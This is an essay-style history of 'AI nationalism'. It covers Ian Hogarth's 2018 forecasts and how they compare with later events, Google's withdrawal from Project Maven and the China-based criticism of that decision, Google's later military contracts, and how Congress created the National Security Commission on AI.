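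In the extreme version of each case, one country gains supremacy. Hogarth didn't say how likely these extremes were. The fusion example also assumes that the first country to build a reactor would keep the technology to itself, but it would probably sell some reactors abroad or see others copy the design. Still, his forecast only requires governments to fear the extreme cases. He pointed out that states are slow to act but then move very fast. The Manhattan Project employed nobody in 1941 and over 100,000 people within three years.

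The effects would differ between countries. Carmaking was over 10 percent of Germany's economy and 4 percent of Britain's, so driverless cars would affect Germany more. Above all, the seven companies that gained most from AI were all American or Chinese. Hogarth called such companies "domestic champions", and thought that countries without one risked becoming economically dependent on whichever country supplied their software, as Lee had described. He compared this dependence to colonialism, citing a March 2018 agreement in which Zimbabwe would send a database of its citizens' faces to the Chinese company CloudWalk in exchange for face recognition technology.

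He listed nine things a government could do, starting with those he thought governments had done most often over the previous decade:

1. Fund machine learning research.
2. Set standards and regulations that suit domestic concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a major customer of domestic champions.
6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
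7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block their partnerships with foreign companies.
9. Nationalise them.

Hogarth expected much more activity towards the bottom of the list over the next few years. Of the nine measures, only the last four restrict foreigners or take companies out of private hands. The first five are ordinary industrial policy, which many governments also use for farming or aircraft.

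### DeepMind

Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, the London company behind AlphaGo. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, and hardly anyone in British politics noticed. Parliament's official record mentions the company once that year, months after the sale, according to the AI Now Institute, an American organisation that studies the AI industry.

Hogarth thought Google had been an excellent owner of DeepMind, but found it hard to believe that Britain wouldn't be better off if the company were independent. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it should now buy DeepMind back. The Conservative MPs he asked always cited British Leyland, a carmaker that the state had rescued in the 1970s with poor results. He thought Labour's leaders cared more about railways. In his newsletter that month, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, the investor Matt Clifford disagreed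 about Labour, because people close to its leaders had told him they were interested in radical ideas about technology.

Blocking the sale would not have been enough, because DeepMind needed money as well as independence. Hogarth estimated that it would have had to raise nearly half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018, with no revenue, and he conceded that this would have been very difficult. Fortune reports that its founder, Demis Hassabis, also wanted to sell to Google in particular and turned down a higher offer from Meta. A government that only stopped the sale would probably have ended up with a smaller and weaker DeepMind. To get the company Hogarth had in mind, it would have had to provide much of the money itself, and Britain's entire AI plan of April 2018 came to only £600 million over several years.

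The AI Now Institute objects that DeepMind may never have been truly independent, since American venture capital was so involved in its early history. But foreign shareholders usually have less control than a foreign parent company, which can decide who runs a business and from where. In August 2026, *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste*, a Bloomberg column carried by ThePrint, reported that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and that his successor was based in California. The columnist calculated that if DeepMind accounted for just 1 percent of Alphabet's value, it would rank in the top quarter of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. The columnist also acknowledged that an independent DeepMind might have struggled to keep its research culture for so long.

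### Prediction and approval

Hogarth used "arms race" mainly as a figure of speech for a competition in which the value of what each side builds depends partly on how strong it is relative to the others. He added that a smaller part of the competition was a literal arms race, in autonomous weapons and cyberattack. This explanation is clearer than most writing from the period, but it comes about halfway through a long essay. Readers who stopped at the summary learned only that "an accelerated arms race" was coming, and his comparisons with the atomic bomb encouraged them to take the phrase literally.

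Hogarth insisted that he was predicting AI nationalism, not recommending it. He called nationalism a dangerous path and thought the competition could shorten the time to AGI. He wanted AI to eventually become a global public good, like GPS or the English language, under a non-profit he imagined as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He named OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in that direction. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

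For Britain, however, Hogarth recommended much of what he predicted. He borrowed George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power over others, and said that smaller countries needed some "AI patriotism" in the short term. He argued that if Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea built up their own AI companies, they would have more influence when governments negotiated global arrangements.

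The essay is weakest on international cooperation. A country with a valuable AI company has more influence in negotiations over cooperation, but also more to lose by sharing. Hogarth's model was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Clifford, who otherwise admired the essay, pointed out that the plan had failed.

### Techno-nationalism and AI sovereignty

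Techno-nationalism is the idea that a country's power depends on controlling strategic technologies, such as telecommunications equipment and semiconductors. AI nationalism applies this idea to AI, and Hogarth called the agenda he foresaw "techno-nationalist".

*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Cambridge report from ai@cam, defines AI sovereignty as a country's ability to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities. A government could pursue it mainly through regulation, or together with allies, without favouring any national champion. Protecting a domestic company for years could still leave the country dependent on foreign chips.

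Other writers soon gave Hogarth's term their own meanings. The Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead* distinguished it from "AI nationalization", by which the author meant combining state and private resources for geopolitical ends, as in China's military-civil fusion. According to the article, five countries had announced some form of AI nationalism by August 2018: China, the United States, India, Britain and France.

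In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that AI nationalism appears chiefly in talk of an arms race, and that American fear of Chinese AI draws on a long history of racism towards Asians. This may help explain why some warnings about China were so persuasive, but it explains less about Hogarth's own example, in which the foreign buyer was American.

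### The forecasts against the record to 2026

| Subject | Hogarth in June 2018 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment screening | More blocked takeovers and investments | US law widened screening in August 2018; a British law covering AI took effect in January 2022 | Right |
| Chip export controls | Not on his list, though he called chips arguably China's weakest link | The US restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 | Missed |
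| State investment | Far more than in 2018 | The US passed large chip subsidies in August 2022 and took about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025 | Right about the direction |
| Talent | States would try to attract it | The US barred some Chinese graduate students in May 2020; China opened a visa for young scientists in October 2025 | Half right |
| Sovereign AI programmes | Britain and similar countries should build and protect their own AI companies | Britain opened a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 | Advice largely taken |
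| Antitrust | No American cases against Google or Amazon | The US government sued Google in October 2020 and Amazon in September 2023 | Wrong |

Investment screening was the easiest of these to predict because it was already under way. Hogarth listed France's announcement in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. He also expected politicians to consider reversing some takeovers, and in November 2022 Britain ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of a chip factory in Wales.

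Hogarth was mainly worried about American buyers, and Britain has rarely blocked them. He had named several independent British companies and asked what the government would do if a large foreign company tried to buy them. Two of them were sold in 2024. The Japanese group SoftBank bought the chip designer Graphcore, and the American firm Thoma Bravo bought the security company Darktrace for about $5 billion. The government allowed both deals. Since January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, which goes beyond anything on Hogarth's list.

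Hogarth recognized China's dependence on imported chips but did not foresee that Washington would exploit it through export controls. He noted that China spent $260 billion a year on importing semiconductor products, more than it spent on oil, and he expected Taiwan to become a greater source of tension. The item on his list closest to export controls is a block on partnerships with foreign companies. This is a serious omission, since export controls were a familiar Cold War policy.

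**State investment** grew, but much less than company spending. Hogarth cited an estimate that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, and thought governments might one day spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He asked what would happen if Britain spent something like its £45 billion defence budget on AI. By 2025 the British figure was £2 billion, according to ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*. That year, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested more than $300 billion, largely in data centres for AI.

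Hogarth had argued that smaller countries could compete with the United States and China because even the leading companies' computing costs, then in the hundreds of millions of dollars, were small next to a government's budget. Within a few years the costs were no longer small by that measure, which undermined his hopes for those countries. The AI Now Institute reported in 2024 that Britain had only 1.4 percent of the world's computing capacity.

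Hogarth discussed talent only as something states would try to attract. Within months, the Russian article added that states might also restrict where experts could study and work, which proved the better forecast. In May 2020 the United States barred graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military-civil fusion policy. Its chip rules of October 2022 limited the help that American citizens could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.

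Sovereign AI became an official British aim, though what makes it sovereign is sometimes unclear. Computer Weekly reports that the fund has given money to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Hassabis founded in 2021. Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called the British debate "slightly dishonest" and said that nobody trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) in Britain. Clegg sits on the board of Nscale, a data centre company. The New Statesman reported that he also told an interviewer that Europe's dependence on American technology was incompatible with "basic sovereignty", and added that he had been in government when Google bought DeepMind.

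Hogarth wrongly predicted that the US government would care more about strengthening its position against China than about enforcing antitrust law. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg's notes for the Senate, which used China as an argument against breaking up Facebook. But the Trump administration sued Google even while it was confronting China over trade and technology. Judges later ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, in August 2024, and had broken the law in online advertising, in April 2025. Hogarth had qualified his forecast with the words "for now", which covers the first two years at most. His mistake was to treat the US government as a single strategist, when the officials who enforce competition law had their own goals and pursued them despite the rivalry with China.

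Hogarth also predicted that leading laboratories would stop publishing some of their research to keep it from malicious actors. The prediction proved correct, though the reason he gave was incomplete. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the details of how it had built the model, citing competition as well as safety.

As for the most drastic action on the list, no government has nationalised a leading AI company.

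### Did the essay encourage what it predicted?

The essay can't have caused most of these policies. China had published its AI plan in 2017, France had already announced its takeover rules, and the American screening bill had been before Congress since November 2017. Hogarth gave such policies a name, "AI nationalism", and argued that governments would be "forced" to act. A politician who already wanted to protect an industry could find that argument convenient, because it makes protection sound like a response to events rather than a choice.

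Some readers turned the forecast into approval of AI nationalism. Less than two weeks after the essay, The Next Web's *Expert predicts 'AI nationalism' will change geopolitical landscape* (2018) called the United States and China "AI nationalists" and credited their lead to AI nationalism, contrasting them with people who "waste time" discussing AI's dangers at the UN. By April 2019 the New Statesman (2019) was citing Hogarth alongside Kai-Fu Lee and saying Lee believed the two powers were "locked in an AI arms race", a description Lee had rejected in his book.

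The best evidence that the essay influenced policymakers comes from Britain. Clifford, whom Hogarth thanked in the essay for his comments, called AI nationalism "the next big idea in geopolitics" in June 2018. In March 2023, while advising the government on foundation models, he said that the essay had "held up really well" and that it was a shame the state had not intervened to keep DeepMind independent (Warnock, 2023, *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF's Matt Clifford*). Three months later the government put Hogarth in charge of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, with initial funding of £100 million. Carter reported in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced* that the taskforce was meant partly to build "sovereign capabilities".

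So people who agreed with the essay came to shape policy. But ChatGPT had appeared by then, and it would have pushed any British government towards similar policies. The AI Now Institute calls Hogarth's essay prescient and the arms race the "founding myth" of British AI policy. It argues that this myth led ministers to ask how fast Britain was moving rather than what kind of AI would benefit the public. But it found that Britain had made little attempt to block takeovers or buy stakes in important companies. This suggests that, at least until 2024, British governments adopted the language of AI nationalism much more readily than its tougher policies.

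Hogarth's work in government was mostly about safety. Shortly before his appointment, he published a Financial Times essay calling for slowing the race to "God-like" AI, and he then appealed for safety researchers to join him (*UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies to avoid conflicts of interest (UK government, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, 2025).

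The AI Security Institute, whose website still listed Hogarth as chair in mid-2026, tests leading AI systems before companies release them. This work gives Britain some of the international standing Hogarth wanted for it in 2018, even though the country has no domestic AI champion. The institute depends on the cooperation of the companies, which are mostly American.

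## The argument from China in the Project Maven dispute

Ian Hogarth expected governments to become major customers of their countries' leading AI companies. But in June 2018, the month he published his essay, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, after months of protest from its staff. Critics replied that Google was refusing to help the American military while its research in Beijing helped the Chinese one. Their worry about research in China was reasonable, but it was a weak argument for working on Maven, and they offered little public evidence that Google had helped the Chinese military. Google has since reversed its position, citing competition between countries as one reason.

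### What Project Maven did

Robert Work founded Maven in April 2017, when he was deputy secretary of defense, because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Twenty-one analysts working full time on one camera system got through only 15 percent of its footage, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?*. Work wanted software that would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst.

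Military analysts and a contractor first labelled objects in sample footage. Companies then supplied algorithms that learned from the labels, and the Maven team installed them in existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, said the project would start with 38 classes of objects and hoped that one analyst could eventually do two or three times as much work. He did not expect AI to select targets "any time soon". In the same talk, covered in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said "We are in an AI arms race", but his example was the big internet companies, not China.

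In the project's founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), Work tied the video task to the campaign against the Islamic State. But he also wrote that the department needed AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and he told the team to move on to other intelligence tasks once the video software succeeded. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, called it a "spark" that would spread AI through the rest of the department (quoted in Allen 2017).

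The technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Maven in March 2018. Google said it was working on one piece of the project, for "non-offensive purposes", using unclassified data and open-source object-recognition software available to any of its cloud customers (eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018)). Critics pointed out that Google was also supplying its engineers' expertise, which not every customer gets.

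### The protest and its reasons

The dispute moved quickly:

- **4 April 2018:** The New York Times reports that more than 3,100 employees have signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. By June the number passes 4,000 (Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*), or about 6 percent of the staff.
- **Mid-May:** About a dozen employees resign, citing ethical concerns and a lack of transparency (Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Academics release a letter of support with more than 90 signatures, which grows to 1,179 by 25 June.
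- **Early June:** Google confirms that it will not renew the contract.
- **7 June:** Pichai publishes a set of AI principles.

The employees' letter, reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *USA* (2018), begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They answered that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks.

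They also said that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not excuse Google's. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote. Their reasons were partly commercial, since they thought the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire good people. They asked Google to cancel Maven and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They did not mention China or a race.

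The academics went into more detail about drone warfare in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, a letter from ICRAC, a committee that campaigns against robotic weapons. They objected to strikes on people whom the military had identified by patterns of behaviour rather than known acts. They predicted that once commanders trusted the software, they would be tempted to reduce or drop human review. They also thought it wrong for a company with users all over the world to ally itself with "one country's military", and asked Google to support a treaty against autonomous weapons.

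Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, suggested that such a treaty might have prevented the dispute, because Google's researchers could then have worked on defence without fearing that AI would kill people (Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*). The treaty would have addressed the worry about autonomous weapons, but not the objections of people who wanted no part in war or who opposed strikes that humans ordered.

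Pichai's principles gave the employees less than they had asked for. Google promised not to build weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance technology that violates "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. These rules might have allowed a second Maven, since software that flags images for human review is arguably not a weapon. Peter Asaro, who helped organise the academics' letter, complained that governments disagree about what the international norms on surveillance are (Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*).

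Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, defended the company's involvement by telling employees that it would be better for the world if militaries worked with Google and not only with traditional defence contractors, according to a New York Times report summarised by Fortune (2018). Fortune's writer called this a rationalization. Brin's argument works if Google could influence how the military used its technology, for example by building in safeguards or threatening to leave. The employees doubted that Google would have much control after delivery. Like them, Brin did not use the argument from China, at least in the reported version of his remarks.

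### From Work to Dunford to Thiel

Robert Work brought China into the dispute. In June 2018, after leaving the Pentagon, he told a technology conference in Washington that Google's withdrawal was dangerous and naive. He later became vice chair of the national commission on AI. He said Maven was "the absolutely least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could have asked Google to do. He agreed that the software might help the military kill people, but said it might also save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians from an attack. He said Google's employees had created an "enormous moral hazard". Economists use that term for people who take risks because others will bear the consequences, but Work seems to have meant that refusing to help can also lead to deaths.

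Google announced an AI centre in Beijing in 2017. Robert Work argued that China's policy of pooling civilian and military technology, known as military-civil fusion, gave the People's Liberation Army (PLA) ties to every major Chinese company and university. He concluded that the Chinese military would use "anything that's going on in that center".

The argument reached Congress on 14 March 2019, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work that indirectly benefited the Chinese government. The acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, said he had not heard the word "refuse", but that there was "a lack of willingness". General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then called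 it "more of a direct benefit". *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019) transcribes the exchange, in which Dunford named no project or technology that the Chinese military had received.

A week later, Dunford said he was concerned about the "second and third order effects" of American business in China (IEEE Spectrum, *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*). That is hard to reconcile with a direct benefit. Meanwhile, President Trump had tweeted that Google was "helping China and their military, but not the U.S." Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military and that it worked with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. Pichai met Trump and Dunford on 27 March, and Trump said afterwards that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military".

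In July 2019 the investor Peter Thiel took the accusation much further in a speech. He asked whether foreign spies had infiltrated Google's AI research, whether its managers thought Chinese intelligence had, and whether that explained their "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military rather than the American one. He wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask these questions. Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here’s What He Doesn’t Get* (2019) found no evidence for the suggestion of infiltration and noted that even Dunford had not claimed that Google worked directly for the Chinese military. Google again denied doing so (Hong Kong Free Press (2019)).

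Thiel made a more serious case in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, published in the New York Times on 1 August and reprinted as Thiel (2019). He argued that AI is a military technology because computer vision and data analysis are useful to any army, and that it was therefore "shocking" for Google to open a laboratory in China while ending a Pentagon contract. He granted that AI also has civilian uses. His reasoning from military usefulness would make every computer a military technology, so on its own it doesn't show which research is too dangerous to do in China.

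Thiel had money at stake on several sides. He was an early investor in DeepMind, sat on the board of Facebook, a competitor of Google, and had co-founded Palantir, one of the defence contractors that Google's employees did not want their company to resemble. *The question of 'patriotism' in U.S.-China tech collaboration* (Su, 2019) reported that critics accused him of stoking trade tensions for his own business advantage.

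The administration did not settle Thiel's charge, which Trump had promised to "take a look" at. On 24 July, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and the president had found nothing of concern, and that Google did "very minimal" work in China, limited to open-source projects (Hendel (2019), in *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*). Two days later Trump tweeted that there "may or may not be" national security concerns. A commentary in Newsday pointed out that Mnuchin was about to resume trade talks with Beijing. He therefore had a reason to avoid a quarrel over Google, which makes his statement only modest evidence in the company's favour.

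### Three premises

Work, Dunford and Thiel did not lay out their argument formally, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. The United States and China are in a race for military AI.
2. When Google refuses Pentagon work, it slows only the American side.
3. Research that Google does in China reaches the Chinese army.

Even if there was an AI race with China, Maven may have had little to do with it. The software was meant to find things like vehicles in video of the Islamic State, which was not a serious competitor in machine learning. Robert Work could reply that Maven was a trial for the whole Defense Department, and in his 2017 memo he did justify the project partly by the need to stay ahead of capable rivals. This reply is fairly good, because Maven probably mattered to competition with China less for its drone video than for teaching the Pentagon how to buy and install AI.

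Work argued that refusals by companies would slow only the American side. The Pentagon could turn to another company, and more than 100 attended an event for potential Maven suppliers in October 2017, according to Air University (2017). But Work said other companies might follow Google's example, which he called a possible "canary in the coal mine". He said Chinese firms had a patriotic duty to share information with the PLA, so there would be no matching refusals in China.

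That asymmetry is a real concern, but Google's refusal was a small part of the Pentagon's difficulty working with AI companies. Eric Gillespie, the founder of Govini, a data company with Work on its board, said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the department. Breaking Defense attributed this mainly to complicated rules and low profits, not ethics.

The point about other suppliers also weakens any claim that the protest kept AI out of drone warfare. If another company did the same work just as well, Google's withdrawal did little to harm the American military or to protect people from drones. The employees could accept this, because they had written that other companies' participation did not change Google's own responsibility.

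Elsa Kania, a defence analyst who studied the Chinese military's interest in AlphaGo, told IEEE Spectrum that there did not seem to be definitive public evidence that Google's activities in China had directly benefited Chinese military technology. Google described the Beijing centre's work as basic research. Moving the centre's researchers to California would not keep published papers or open-source software from the Chinese military.

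Kania also gave the best reply. Google's current and potential partners included Fudan and Tsinghua, two universities committed to military-civil fusion, and she saw a "real risk" that Google would help the Chinese military by transferring technology and training talented people. Engineers can learn a great deal at Google that isn't in any paper and then take jobs elsewhere. But Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also had research centres in China, and Kania thought the same concerns applied to other companies and universities.

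In at least one case, a lead scientist from Google took part in research in Beijing with possible military uses. The research produced software that helps people select moving targets on a touch screen more than 50 percent faster and nearly 80 percent more accurately. Chinese researchers told Chen, of the South China Morning Post, that a fighter pilot could use it. The institute involved also listed uses in medicine and education, and Google denied contributing to the Chinese military. The case doesn't show that the PLA used the software, and it is far from enough to support Work's "anything" or Thiel's claim that Chinese policy "mandates" sharing all research with the army.

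Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that Google should have continued with Maven. If research in Beijing helps the Chinese army, the natural remedy is to close or restrict the Beijing centre, which Google could have done without taking a Pentagon contract. If the race is serious enough that every capable American company ought to help the military, Google ought to help whether or not it has an office in Beijing. The comparison with China was mainly a charge that Google was inconsistent.

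### Dragonfly

Google made this accusation easier with Dragonfly, a planned search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship. Most employees who protested learned of it from news reports in August 2018, two months after the company announced its AI principles. When Google left the Chinese search market in 2010, Brin had called opposition to censorship a "key issue". Now the company seemed willing to accept Beijing's conditions but not the Pentagon's. However, Dragonfly was not a military project, and Google had not launched it by July 2019, when the company confirmed that the project had ended (Engadget's *White House* (2019)).

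The charge of inconsistency fits Google's managers better than its protesting staff. Meyer (2018) reports in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* that as many as 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining about the secrecy around Dragonfly. They referred to the revolt over Maven and wrote that the AI principles alone were "not enough", since Dragonfly had gone ahead with them in place. People who object both to helping the Pentagon analyse drone video and to helping Beijing censor search results are not favouring China.

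### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

On 4 February 2025, Google revised its principles to remove its promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, attributed the change to growing global competition for AI leadership and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (MR Online). Google's critics had used a stronger form of this premise against the company. Hassabis had once signed a pledge against autonomous weapons.

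In spring 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The two sides state in the contract that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said that Google has to remove any safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. These terms are much broader than those Google described for its part in Maven in 2018, which were non-offensive purposes and unclassified data.

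About 600 employees signed a letter of protest when news of the likely deal leaked in April, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Google did not back down, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position. She also said Google had learned from 2018 to restrict internal discussion, and had closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind said that many colleagues did not know about the contract.

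Competition with China probably made Google's 2025 change easier to defend, but it does not seem to have decided the 2026 contract. By then OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, and Google could argue that refusing carried legal and business risks. Anthropic had refused. In response, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. When Google left Maven in 2018, it faced hostile speeches and a presidential tweet, but no such penalty.

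## How Congress created the National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) two months after Google decided to leave Project Maven. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became its chair, and Robert Work, who had attacked Google's decision, became vice chair. In the section of law that created the commission, Congress asked how the United States could keep its technological advantage, but did not name China or call AI a race. Within two years, the commissioners went from writing about "competition" to "winning". Their advice was more careful than "winning" suggests, and some of it became policy.

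### From Stefanik's bill to section 1051

Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging military threats, introduced the original bill on 20 March 2018. She said it was critical to national security and the economy that the United States become "the global leader" in AI, according to FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits*. She did not mention China in the remarks that reporters quoted, but some reporters made the connection. Doubleday (2018), in *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission*, linked the bill to fears that the United States would fall behind as Beijing pursued its 2030 goal.

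Stefanik's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), proposed a commission with 11 members, up to $10 million and an end date of 1 October 2020. On 9 May, Senators Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, introduced a broader version, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). Their bill added displaced workers, stolen intellectual property and police use of AI to the subjects the commission would study, and would let members publish dissents.

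Neither bill passed on its own. Congress instead put the commission into section 1051 of the annual defence authorisation act. Thomas (2018), in *Trump Signs National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, names Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind the provision. The House passed the final text by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, and President Trump signed it on 13 August at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district. These majorities are weak evidence of support for the commission, because members were voting on the whole defence programme.

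The mandate changed along the way:

| Subject | House bill | Senate bill | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the commission should address | National security and defence, including economic risk | National and economic security | National security and defence |
| Ethics | Future uses of AI | Future uses of AI | Future uses in national security and defence |
| Sharing of training data | Data-driven industries | Data-driven industries | National security and defence industries |
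| Privacy protection | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Displaced workers | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Members | 11 | 15 | 15 |

American competitiveness comes first in all three lists, followed by ways to keep a technological advantage. Congress did not ask the commission whether the United States was in a race, or whether trying to stay ahead might be dangerous. But it ordered a study of the risks of military AI, and Stefanik's wording covered American advances as well as foreign ones. Neither bill mentions arms control. The closest they come is a reference to the laws of war and "escalation dynamics", the ways a crisis can grow into a larger conflict. Congress kept that reference in the Act.

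The Act's narrower wording meant the commissioners would study universities, immigration and research budgets mainly for their effect on national security. An economist or a privacy lawyer might have looked at the same subjects differently.

Other parts of the Act dealt with China openly. Congress ordered the president to produce a government-wide China strategy, tightened the screening of foreign investment, and called for export controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". Members who voted for the commission almost certainly knew that the competitor their colleagues had in mind was China.

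Trump welcomed the commission but objected in his signing statement that members of Congress would appoint 12 of the 15 commissioners, even though the commission was supposed to be part of the executive branch (White House, 2018).

### The commissioners

Six Republicans and six Democrats in Congress each appointed one commissioner. The Department of Defense appointed two and the Department of Commerce one. The commissioners' positions below are as of around January 2019.

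| Commissioner | Position | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Technical adviser to Alphabet | Mac Thornberry (R) |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | CNAS, a think tank; former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D) |
| Safra Catz | Co-chief executive of Oracle | Devin Nunes (R) |
| Steve Chien | Head of an AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D) |
| Mignon Clyburn | Open Society Foundations fellow; former communications regulator | Frank Pallone (D) |
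| Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund | Mark Warner (D) |
| Ken Ford | Head of the Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Bill Nelson (D) |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University | John Thune (R) |
| Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft Research Labs | Adam Smith (D) |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R) |
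| Gilman Louie | Partner in a venture capital firm | Department of Commerce |
| William Mark | Head of computing research at SRI International | Department of Defense |
| Jason Matheny | Former director of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Richard Burr (R) |
| Katharina McFarland | Consultant; former Pentagon head of acquisition | Jim Inhofe (R) |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Department of Defense |

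Warner had first chosen a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve, according to Inside Defense. Louie also sat on technical advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin.

Most of the commissioners already developed AI, invested in it or bought it for the government. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* noted that Google, which had just given up its Maven contract, in effect had two representatives, Schmidt and Moore. It predicted that the commission's conclusions would be agreeable to the technology industry.

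### A slow start in 2019

The commissioners' first report was due in February 2019, but they did not meet until 11 March. By mid-July they and their staff had received more than 100 briefings, some classified, according to a draft report by the NSCAI (2019). They had also split into four working groups on research, national security applications, the workforce, and international competition and cooperation.

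The commissioners published the initial report on 31 July. "There's not a lot of substance in the report," Work told journalists in a call covered by C4ISRNET's *National Security Commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019). He said they had held back because they did not want to revise their recommendations each time the technology changed. The next defence bill gave them until March 2021 to finish.

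### A competition without a scorecard

The commissioners delivered their first substantive findings to Congress on 4 November, in the NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019). Schmidt, Work and their colleagues argued that the AI revolution and renewed great-power competition had arrived together, and that the combination threatened American military superiority. They called China "our most serious strategic competitor". They wrote that if current trends continued, the United States could stop being the main base for AI research and development within ten years.

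Their evidence on China was mixed. They cited a thirtyfold rise in Chinese research spending between 1991 and 2015, but, like Hurd and Kelly the year before, they used a figure for all research, not just AI. They also cited a more relevant forecast that Chinese researchers would soon write more of the most-cited AI papers, and described Chinese technology companies that served national goals and the use of face recognition to repress minorities.

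The commissioners counted more than 2,000 AI start-ups in the United States, twice as many as in any other country. About 80 percent of foreigners who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed there. Like Preston McAfee in his review of Kai-Fu Lee's book, the commissioners doubted that China's huge stores of data gave it a general advantage.

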